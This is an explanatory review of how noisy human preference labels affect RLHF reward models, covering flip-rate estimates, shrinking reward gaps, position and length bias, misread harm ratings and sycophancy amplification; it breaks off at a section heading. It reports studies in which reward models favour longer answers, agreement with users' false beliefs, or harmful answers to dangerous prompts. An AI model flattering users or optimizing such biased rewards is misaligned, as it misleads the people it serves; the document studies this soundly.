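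*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows that a model can badly misjudge people's preferences. On pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the personalized response 45% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge chose it 67% of the time, and a reward model with access to the participant's information chose it 81% of the time. The GPT-5.2 judge matched the participants' choices in only 58% of cases. A developer who used it to audit these labels would have rejected about 42% of them, even though the participants were judging answers to their own questions.

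Models also tend to disagree with people on items where people disagree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labeling studies and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven more reliable tasks, people averaged 0.61 with each other, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A list of labels that a model rejects will therefore contain many contested judgments along with the errors. Before flipping any labels, a developer should have people review a random sample of the list, ideally including the original raters.

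### Careless answers in surveys

Psychologists have spent decades counting survey respondents who answer without paying attention. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, cite estimates from 3% to 46%, with 8–12% typical. In their own study of 1,112 Turkish university students, 126 (11.3%) failed to choose "Neutral" when an item told them to. *Understanding professional development challenges of Chinese public health professionals* cites a review with higher rates, from 20% to 50%.

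Part of this spread comes from how carelessness is defined. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* applied several definitions to 33,626 short questionnaires. Only 0.13% were answered in an average of one second or less per question. A test based on how little the answers varied flagged 0.7% as careless at its strictest threshold and 10.1% at its loosest.

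These rates are mostly shares of people or questionnaires, not of individual answers. If 8–12% of raters clicked at random on every pair, and everyone did the same number of pairs, the random clicking rate λ would also be 8–12% and the flip rate would be half that, 4–6%. Someone who fails one check may still answer most questions properly, which would lower both rates. But a paid rater working for hours may satisfice more than a student filling in a 15-minute questionnaire, which would raise them. The conversion also leaves out polarity errors. The closest survey figure for those is the 10.2% of Google Fonts visitors who chose the wrong option on one reversed question.

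Every estimate in the table below depends on an assumption about what it leaves out.

| Estimate | Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5% of HH-RLHF labels | 63% agreement between researchers and raters, with all disagreement treated as independent flips | Close pairs, differences of taste, shared errors, and any difference in care between the two groups |
| 16.4% of InstructGPT labels | 72.6% agreement between raters, treated in the same way | Close pairs, differences of taste and shared errors |
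| 20% of labels, or about 9% if many repeats were ties | 51 of 75 choices repeated after three days | Errors that a rater makes twice, and changes of mind |
| 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of Reddit summary labels | Labels that reward models scored the other way | Minority views, close pairs, and errors that the reward models learned |
| 2.4% of HH-RLHF labels | Faulty records found by checking flagged pairs | Errors in the pairs that nobody checked |
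| 15–20% of HH-RLHF labels | Random records that Gemini judged to be wrong | Minority views, and the stricter standards of other models |
| 4–6% of labels | Half of the typical 8–12% rate of careless survey respondents | Polarity errors, shortcuts such as going by length, and people who are careless only some of the time |

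## What random flips do to the learned reward

The harm from a given flip rate depends on which labels are flipped. The simplest case is random flips, which are equally likely on every pair. Slips of the hand are nearly random, and so are flips by raters who click without reading, provided they do it as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Random flips make the learned reward gaps between responses too small and increase the number of labels a developer needs to tell similar responses apart. The better response usually still gets the higher learned reward.

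### Why the gaps shrink

Suppose response A is better than B by a true reward gap of Δ, so careful raters choose A with probability σ(Δ). A label for A can arise in two ways. A careful choice of A can reach the file unchanged, with probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or a flip can turn a careful choice of B into A, with probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding these gives

P(label favors A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for flips. Given enough labels, training therefore settles on the gap that would produce this share of labels if every rater had been careful. Writing q for the share, the learned gap is

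log(q / (1 − q)).

With a flip rate of ε = 0.2 and a true reward gap of Δ = 2, careful raters choose A 88% of the time, but only 73% of the labels favor A. The reward model learns a gap of 0.99, about half the true one. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship and uses it to build a corrected loss.

Flips also limit the learned reward gap between two responses that raters compare directly. If every careful rater prefers A but 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a single pair with an undisputed winner. The model's predicted probability that the winner would be preferred settled near 80% with 20% of labels flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped.

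The table gives the learned gap for three true gaps. Its last column shows how many times more labels it takes to find the winner of a close pair.

| Flip rate ε | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 | Ceiling | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.65 | 2.94 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
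| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 25 times |

Very small gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and large gaps shrink proportionally more. At a flip rate of 20%, true gaps of 2 and 4 become 0.99 and 1.32, so the learned reward barely separates a clearly better response from an overwhelmingly better one. A developer who knows ε can reverse the calculation, but near the ceiling a tiny error in the learned gap becomes a large error in the estimated true gap. For example, learned gaps of 1.30 and 1.35 correspond to true gaps of about 3.7 and 4.6.

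Smaller gaps also weaken the next stage of training. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose β is 1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to produce A or B. A gap of 2 would make A 7.4 times as likely as B, but the learned gap of 0.99 makes it only 2.7 times as likely. Lowering β can compensate for how much small gaps shrink, but large gaps will still have too little influence.

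### The cost in labels

Random flips shrink the preferred response's average lead but don't reverse it. If careful raters choose A with probability ½ + d and each label is flipped with probability ε < ½, the expected share of labels for A is ½ + (1 − 2ε)d. The random error in that share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

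If A's true reward is 0.2 higher than B's, careful raters choose A about 55% of the time. It takes roughly 400 careful labels before A's expected lead is twice its standard error. With 20% of labels flipped, A's share falls to 53%, and it takes about 1,100 labels, or 2.8 times as many.

No developer would collect 1,100 labels for one pair, but roughly the same arithmetic applies when the reward model learns from many pairs how much to value a quality that makes only a small difference, such as a note on altitude in a cooking answer. The model has the most trouble learning qualities that are both subtle and rare, because the dataset may contain too few examples to make up for the flips.

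Measuring the size of a large gap takes even more labels. For a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, reaching the same precision as without flips takes about 5.2 times as many labels, even if the developer knows the flip rate exactly. The better response is still easy to identify, because 73% of labels favor A.

### When the order survives

People often argue that random flips are harmless as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, and for a single pair this is correct, given enough labels. The formula ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) gives more than 50% whenever Δ is positive and ε is below one half, so the better response should still win most of the labels. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly when a developer uses it to pick the best one. Changing the scores would make no difference as long as better responses still scored higher.

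However, flips shrink gaps, and shrunken gaps don't add up the way true gaps do. Suppose raters compare C directly with A, and C is 4.4 points worse. They never compare D with A, but they do compare B with A and D with B. B is 2.0 points worse than A, and D is 2.2 points worse than B, so D is 4.2 points worse than A and slightly better than C.

| Comparison | True gap | Learned gap with 20% flips |
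|---|---|---|
| A over C | 4.4 | 1.34 |
| A over B | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| B over D | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| A over D, through B | 4.2 | 2.03 |

The reward model now ranks D below C, even though it correctly orders every pair that raters compared. Collecting more labels for the same three pairs would only increase the model's confidence in the mistake. Comparing A with D directly would help, because those labels alone would imply a gap of 1.33, just less than C's 1.34.

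Real datasets rarely contain such chains of responses, but reward models add up the value of different qualities in a similar way. Suppose that avoiding dangerous advice is worth 4 points, while clear formatting and useful detail are worth 1.5 points each. If raters only see pairs that differ in one of these qualities, a flip rate of 20% reduces the 4 points to 1.32 and each 1.5 to 0.80. A safe but plain answer should beat a dangerous one with good formatting and detail by 4 points to 3, but the reward model scores the dangerous answer higher, at 1.60 to 1.32. The dangerous answer still wins at a flip rate of 10%, by 2.24 to 2.05, but at 5% the safe answer wins narrowly.

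Random flips are less likely to change the learned ranking when comparisons are more varied. If raters compare every response with every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their total wins. Random flips reduce the differences between these totals but do not change their expected order. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes another favorable case, in which each score is a weighted sum of a response's features. Ordinary training then finds the right relative weights if flips are unrelated to the features and the features are symmetrically distributed.

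Even then, a limited dataset leaves errors in the order of responses. Luo and colleagues simulated such scores with flip rates from 10% to 40%. Correcting for the overall flip rate can restore the size of the scores, and it reduced the average error in the weights from 63% to 41% of their true size. But it left the weights' direction, which determines that order, about 0.38 radians (22 degrees) from the truth, because it can't replace the information lost to flips. With correct labels, the direction was off by 0.15 radians (9 degrees).

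### Why accuracy falls so slowly

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the "chosen" response the higher score. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models from four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure was 79%, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF.

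Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that. A model that keeps 90% of its best accuracy gets 63% of pairs right, so it has lost 7 of its 20 points above chance, about a third.

Shen and colleagues also saw the shrinkage directly. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. In one test, this cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident and the flips happened to offset that.

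Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels flipped, then measured their accuracy and average reward gap on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. For the smaller model, with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. But its average reward gap halved at a flip rate of about 16%. For a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%.

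The 33% figure is surprising because, under the shrinkage formula, small gaps should halve when 25% of labels are flipped, and larger gaps should halve at even lower rates. Each model saw the data only once, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to reach the gaps the formula predicts. Wu also didn't test any rate between 30% and 50%, so the 33% figure depends on the curve he fitted. The experiment is some evidence that larger models tolerate flips better, but it compares only two models, which also differ in design.

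A small change in accuracy can hide many changed predictions. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's smaller model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Many of these were probably near-ties. Retraining on the same labels with different random settings might also have changed some of them, so the flips may not explain the full 11%.

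Flips in the test labels also hide some of the damage. If a share t of the test labels are random flips, the measured fall in accuracy is 1 − 2t times the true fall. With t between 10% and 15%, the measured fall of 4.5 points would correspond to a true fall of about 6 points.

A later experiment with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, found a similar pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), accuracy on HH-RLHF was 63.3% with the original labels, 62.9% with another 20% flipped, and 57.0% with 40% flipped. At 40%, the model had lost nearly half of its advantage over random guessing.

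### Does noise make length matter more?

Wu argues that accuracy holds up partly because models trained on noisier labels rely more on superficial features. His main evidence is a reported rise in the correlation between a response's length and its score, but the two figures he compares use different measures. With the original labels, the Pearson correlation, which uses the actual scores, is 0.16. With half the labels flipped, the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is 0.39.

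The appendix gives Pearson correlations, which allow a fairer comparison. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% flipped, 0.29 with 30% and 0.15 with 50%. Reliance on length therefore increased up to a flip rate of 30%, though by less than the headline figures suggest. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the scores were so close that tiny differences could determine their order. The 0.39 shows that these differences tended to follow length, but not that the model had learned a strong preference for long answers.

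The need for more labels to offset random flips could explain the increase up to 30%. Length is easy to learn, so a model may pick it up even from noisy data, while subtler qualities need more examples than the dataset has. If this is right, even random flips can indirectly favor long answers. Wu's experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

### From scores to better answers

A simple way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used reward models trained with different flip rates to choose among them. He then scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. When a model trained on the original labels made the selection, the average score improved by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the flip rate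 rose, and at 50% it was about zero.

The zero is expected, because labels flipped half the time carry no information. The more useful finding is that even this reward model gave higher scores to the responses it selected as N increased. The highest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of four, so a rising score doesn't show that the responses are getting better.

Wang and colleagues trained two newer language models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and on Reddit summaries, adding random flips to the original labels. They used a more independent judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the resulting response to one from the model before preference training. In the first test, an ordinary reward model chose the best of 20 responses. In the second, DPO trained the language model directly.

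| Model and data | Best of 20, with 0%, 20% and 40% added flips | DPO, with 0%, 20% and 40% added flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0%, 78.3%, 69.7% | 85.4%, 80.4%, 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4%, 76.4%, 69.1% | 72.2%, 64.6%, 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4%, 55.5%, 43.9% | 75.4%, 68.2%, 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3%, 76.2%, 63.3% | 73.9%, 65.4%, 54.5% |

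Flipping the first 20% of labels lowered performance by 2 to 9 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 7 to 13. The second drop was larger in all eight cases. For Qwen on HH-RLHF, selection with 40% added flips produced worse answers than no selection, although the no-selection baseline may not have been a random one of the 20 responses.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) had earlier found an even steeper decline at high flip rates. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Its scores determined which answer in each pair was correct, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong. They trained a smaller model with DPO on summaries and conversations, then used the reward model to compare the smaller model's answers before and after training.

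Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in flips reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels flipped, the trained model still won more than half of the comparisons. At 50%, where the labels are pure noise, it won fewer than half, so training had made it worse. Gao and colleagues emphasize the 30-point drop in their abstract, but it applies only to data that is already close to useless. Two other kinds of noise, which fall mainly on close pairs, did about as much harm as random flips at the same rate. However, Wu found that deliberately flipping the closest pairs did far more harm than flipping clear ones.

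Luo and colleagues compared chatbots trained on flipped labels with one trained by the same method on the original labels. Without flips, the win rate was 50% by construction. It fell to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The original labels, from the UltraFeedback dataset, came from a language model, and another model judged the results. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding flips but provides little evidence about human raters' errors.

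### How far more data can help

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of labels. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons and judged the selected responses. The greatest improvement in quality grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

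The pattern persisted with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the large model's preferred answer. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 95% of the variation in improvement, down from 99% without noise. But a good fit doesn't show that the noise was harmless, because it reflects only the curve's shape, which can stay the same while noise lowers the curve.

Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model instead of flipping labels at random, so close pairs often went to the lower-scoring response and clear ones rarely did. Careful raters behave this way if the Bradley–Terry model is right, and such errors don't shrink the gaps in learned reward. The study is good evidence that more data can average out ordinary disagreement over close pairs, but weaker evidence that it can average out careless clicking.

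Combining the scaling pattern with the number of extra labels needed to offset random flips gives a rough idea of what those flips might do. If 20% of labels are flipped, 300,000 labels contain about as much information on close pairs as 108,000 careful ones. Under the √log M pattern, this loses about 14% of the improvement gained by going from 600 labels to 300,000. A flip rate of 30% loses about 26%, and a rate of 40% loses about 48%. The calculation leaves out the ordering errors that shrunken gaps can cause, but it helps explain why the damage is modest at first and then grows quickly.

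### Flips already in the data

In most of these experiments, "0% flipped" means only that the researchers added no flips. Wang and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF already contains some. Wu estimates that 10–15% of its labels were noisy before he changed any, but he infers this from the 63% agreement between researchers and raters, which isn't enough to determine the noise rate.

Wu describes his flips as additional to the existing ones, but the two rates don't simply add up, because flipping a label that was already wrong makes it right. If a share ε₀ of labels are wrong and a researcher flips a random share s, the new flip rate is

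ε₀ + s − 2ε₀s.

With 12% of labels already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels brings the total wrong to about 35%, not 42%. Because the experiments start with data that already contains errors, they measure the harm from adding more but can't show how much a reward model would gain from removing the existing ones.

This also weakens Wu's best-of-N test. His judge learned from the original HH-RLHF labels, so it and the reward models it evaluates can share the faults of those labels. For example, the judge may reward the false links that raters often preferred. The test measures how far added flips move a reward model's choices from those of the original model, not how much worse the choices become. Gao and colleagues' design avoids this problem, but only by replacing people with a model.

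### Whether the noise averages out

For flip rates up to about 20%, the evidence mostly supports the view that random noise averages out in a large dataset. Accuracy falls by a few points at most, and the resulting chatbots' win rates usually fall by less than 10 points. A halved reward gap does not harm best-of-N selection if the responses stay in the same order, and a developer can partly compensate for it in reinforcement learning.

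The opposing view is right that a developer can't see the damage from accuracy alone. Wu's test set was large enough to make a 4.5-point fall unmistakable, but he could recognize the fall only because he had also trained a model without the added flips. A developer with a single dataset who sees an accuracy of, say, 63% can't tell whether the labels are bad or the pairs are close. Overall accuracy can also look respectable even when the reward model misjudges rare, subtle or very important qualities.

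Small reward gaps are ambiguous in the same way. If 73% of labels favor A, the true gap could be 2 with a flip rate of 20%, or 0.99 with no flips. A developer needs pairs with an obvious winner to tell the two explanations apart.

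## What systematic flips do to the learned reward

Random flips reduce the better response's lead but don't reverse it. Systematic flips, whose probability depends on the pair, can put the worse response ahead even when most of the labels are correct.

Whether systematic flips reverse the learned preference depends mainly on whether they favor one response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives every pair its own flip rate ε, based on the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and the size of the reward gap. As with random flips, the better response still wins most of the labels on any pair where ε is below one half. Above that, a label is evidence for the response marked as worse. This model assumes that raters flip a choice of A as often as a choice of B, so it can describe raters who make more mistakes when responses are long, but not raters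 who favor the longer response. A bias toward one response can reverse the preference at a flip rate much lower than one half.

### Always clicking left

Suppose 20% of labels come from raters who always click the left response. If software places the responses on random sides, these clicks have the same effect as randomly flipping 10% of all labels.

Now suppose a developer is comparing a new chatbot with an old one and always shows the new one on the left. The new chatbot gets all of the careless clicks, so if careful raters prefer it with probability p, it wins

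0.2 + 0.8p

of the comparisons. It wins 60% if the two chatbots are equally good, and more than half even if only 38% of careful raters prefer it.

*SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, describes placing each model on a random side for every comparison and discarding the answers of raters who almost always choose the same side. The first precaution is more important because the second can easily miss raters who are careless only some of the time. A rater who clicks left without looking on a fifth of pairs and judges the rest properly will choose the left response only about 60% of the time.

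People can also favor a position without knowing it. Wu cites an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. This habit is difficult to measure in raters, because they may remember a comparison when they see it again with the sides swapped. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, left it unmeasured for that reason. Language models used as judges have the same weakness. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, the models compared responses on relevance in both orders. They chose the first response both times in 17.9% of comparisons and the second both times in 2.9%.

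### Going by length

Random placement does not help when raters favor the longer response, because a response has the same length on either side. Suppose 20% of labels go to the longer response regardless of quality, and the longer response in a pair is worse by 0.5 points. Careful raters choose it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378, so its total share of the labels is

0.8 × 0.378 + 0.2 = 50.2%.

The worse response wins, even though only about 12% of the labels are flips. The other labels based on length match what a careful rater would have chosen anyway. If the same number of flips were random, the longer response would win only 41% of the time.

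Collecting more labels makes this mistake more likely. The longer response would come out ahead only slightly more than half the time with 1,000 labels for the pair, about 90% of the time with 100,000, and almost always with a million. Developers don't collect that many labels for one pair, but a reward model can learn the same bias from many pairs in which one response is longer.

If a share λ of labels favor the longer response regardless of quality, that response wins most comparisons whenever its true reward minus the shorter one's is above log(1 − 2λ). The table gives examples for different values of λ.

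| Labels that go by length | Gap learned between equally good responses | How much worse the longer one can be and still win | Share of careful raters the shorter one needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 63% |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 71% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 1.61 | 83% |

At 50%, the longer response wins however bad it is.

It is hard to tell how many real labels are based on length. In *PRIMEAPE*, people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response in 85.6% of comparisons, but the longer responses may have been more relevant. Pairs that people called a tie are a better test of the model judges. When a judge chose a winner in such a pair, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. That is the rate we would expect if the judge chose by length in about 37% of these cases and split evenly in the rest.

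Replacing raters with a model can make the problem worse, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses by 11 points more than people did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favored them by about 2 points less. Such flips are also hard to find afterwards. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated flips in robot control tasks that depended on features of the options, and existing methods for removing noise had trouble detecting them.

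### Mistakes on close pairs

Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, which take more effort to judge. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) likewise describes flips on close pairs as more realistic than uniform noise.

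Mistakes on close pairs should do limited damage if they don't favor either response. Reversing every label on a pair with a true gap of 0.2 changes the learned gap to −0.2, an error of 0.4, while reversing every label on a pair with a gap of 3 produces an error of 6. Raters who guess on close pairs do even less harm, because their labels are random rather than reversed. The reward model still loses its best evidence about subtle differences, which matters because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality.

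Wu found the opposite. He trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest, and compared them with models trained on the original labels. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the large-gap pairs left most of it. For the smaller of his two models, flipping the small-gap pairs changed 40% of predictions on the test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-gap pairs and 20% for a random 30%.

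How Wu chose the pairs may explain this. He doesn't specify which model supplied the gaps or whether "smallest" refers to signed or absolute gaps. The smallest signed gaps are the most negative and belong to pairs where the model already disagrees with the label, while the smallest absolute gaps belong to near-ties.

Neither reading predicts Wu's result. Wang and colleagues found negative gaps on about 25% of HH-RLHF's training pairs, so their models' rankings agreed with about 75% of the labels. The table shows how many labels would still agree after each kind of flipping. The third column assumes that labels agree with the ranking on 55% of the closest pairs and 90% of the clearest ones.

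| Pairs flipped | Labels that agree, if gaps have signs | Labels that agree, if signs are ignored | Predictions changed in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Smallest 30% | 95% | 72% | 40% |
| Largest 30% | 45% | 51% | 23% |

On both readings, flipping the labels of pairs with the smallest gaps should do the least harm, and flipping those with the largest gaps should do the most. Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Flipping the labels of pairs with the lowest signed gaps improved their reward models, and the models learned almost nothing from near-ties.

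Flipping the labels on clear pairs should do more damage than flipping them on near-ties. Wu suggests that close pairs have an outsized influence on training, and this is partly true when labels are correct. A label on a near-tie produces a gradient on the reward gap with a magnitude of about 0.5, compared with 0.05 for a correct label on a pair with a gap of 3. But reversing the label on the clear pair raises that 0.05 to 0.95.

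Wu's results would make more sense if the ranking had been reversed, so that the "smallest" gaps were really the largest. Or the small gaps may have come mostly from one part of the dataset, such as the comparisons about harm, so that flipping them reversed the preferences on a whole topic. The published description isn't detailed enough to test either idea. For now, the better evidence is Gao and colleagues' finding that noise on close pairs is about as damaging as random flips.

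### Shifts along a scale

A rater can misuse a graded scale without reversing any preferences. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2's seven-level preferences, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. Their method learns thresholds that convert the gap between two responses' rewards into a preference level, so a gap of 1 might count as "slightly better" and a gap of 3 as "much better".

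The labels were corrupted in two ways. One moved a label one level up or down, each with probability one half. The other replaced the label with a level chosen at random. The table shows the resulting accuracy on two public benchmarks for reward models.

| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, one level | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, one level | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
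| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Moving every label by one level did almost no harm, while replacing every label at random left the model's accuracy near chance. Differences of a few points mean little, since accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.8% to 84.6% when the share of shifted labels increased from 75% to 100%.

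A one-level shift does little damage because it never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. "A slightly better" becomes either a tie or "A better". Replacing a label at random reverses the preference three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test raters who read the whole scale backwards. Such raters turn +3 into −3, and adjusting the thresholds can't restore the right order.

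Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level changes "systematic shift noise", but the changes are random in direction. A uniform shift would move every label the same way, as when a rater always answers one level too far to the left. This is not a reversal, because pairs with a stronger preference for A still rank higher on the scale than pairs with a weaker one. If software randomizes which side each response appears on, a shift to the left favors each response half the time, much like the noise in the experiment. If the new chatbot is always on the left, every tie becomes a slight preference for it. On a scale without a midpoint, a one-level shift can turn a slight preference for A into a slight preference for B.

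### Harm ratings read as quality ratings

Polarity errors can be confined to one kind of task. A rater asked to choose the more harmful response may choose the better one out of habit. A developer merging two datasets can make a similar mistake by treating a harm score of 90 as a quality score of 90.

Suppose comparisons about harm make up a quarter of a dataset, roughly as in HH-RLHF, and raters reverse 20% of them, for an overall flip rate of only 5%. On the harm comparisons, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.99, while the gaps on helpfulness stay the same. Consider a response that is 2 points better on safety and 1.5 points worse on helpfulness. It should win by 0.5, but if the reward model adds up the two qualities, it loses by 0.51. If the same number of flips were spread at random over the whole dataset, it would still win by about 0.38.

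If software reverses all the harm comparisons, the overall flip rate is 25%. Random flips at that rate would reduce accuracy by a few points. But the reward model can usually distinguish the affected conversations by their prompts, in which users ask for something dangerous or try to provoke abuse. It can therefore learn to reward good answers to ordinary questions and harmful answers to dangerous ones.

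Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. If the model would normally get 70% of both helpfulness and harm pairs right, it now gets 70% right on helpfulness and 30% on harm, or 60% overall on correctly labeled test data. But if the test labels went through the same faulty code, its measured accuracy is still 70%.

Mistakes in harm ratings can also skew in one direction without fully reversing the ratings. In PluriHarms, for example, less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, though it isn't clear that those scores were wrong.

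### How optimization enlarges a small bias

Training a chatbot to earn a high reward can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false.

The analysis uses pairs in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. It averages the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), over all the pairs, where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, this average equals the average score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones.

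Strong preferences count for more than weak ones in this average. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time on nine pairs and 5% of the time on a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.20 on each of the nine and −2.94 on the tenth, which average to −0.11. The correcting responses therefore score higher on average, even though most raters preferred the agreeing response in nine of the ten pairs.

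At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β scales each response's original probability in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the response's learned reward. The chatbot therefore agrees with the user more often than before if this factor is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. With a strong penalty, this depends on which group has the higher average reward, but with a weak one, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average.

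The same formula applies to length. If 20% of labels pick the longer response because of its length, the learned reward gap between two equally good responses of different lengths is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The table shows what happens to a chatbot that initially writes the longer response half the time.

| Penalty β | Odds of the longer response | Share of longer responses after training |
|---|---|---|
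| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

The labels favored the longer response 60% of the time. The chatbot matches that rate when the penalty weight β is 1 and far exceeds it when the penalty is weaker.

Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly disappears when the original chatbot almost never agrees with false beliefs. Whether it does depends on the size of the penalty, β. With the same reward gap of 0.41, a behavior that starts at 1% rises to only 1.5% when β is 1, but to 37% when β is 0.1.

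Best-of-N selection amplifies bias differently from reinforcement learning because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the pair where the longer response was 0.5 points worse, that response was preferred in 50.2% of the labels, so its learned reward is 0.008 higher. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 would raise its odds by only about 8%, but best-of-N selection between these two responses would always choose it.

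Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and sycophancy on factual questions. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong, or had the user challenge the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

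These results show that public reward models often reward agreement with a false belief, and that selecting answers by reward score then increases this agreement. The second finding partly follows from the experiment's design, because the same kind of score was used to sort the questions and select the answers, although the two steps used responses from different chatbots. The experiment started with reward models that were already trained, so it does not show that raters' mistakes caused the bias.

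A rater who reads both responses carefully and shares the user's false belief may sincerely prefer the one that agrees, so a preference for agreement may not be a flip. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this happens more often when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, as in HH-RLHF. They have not tested this, but a developer could by having other raters judge the same pairs.

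### A hypothesis about stressed raters

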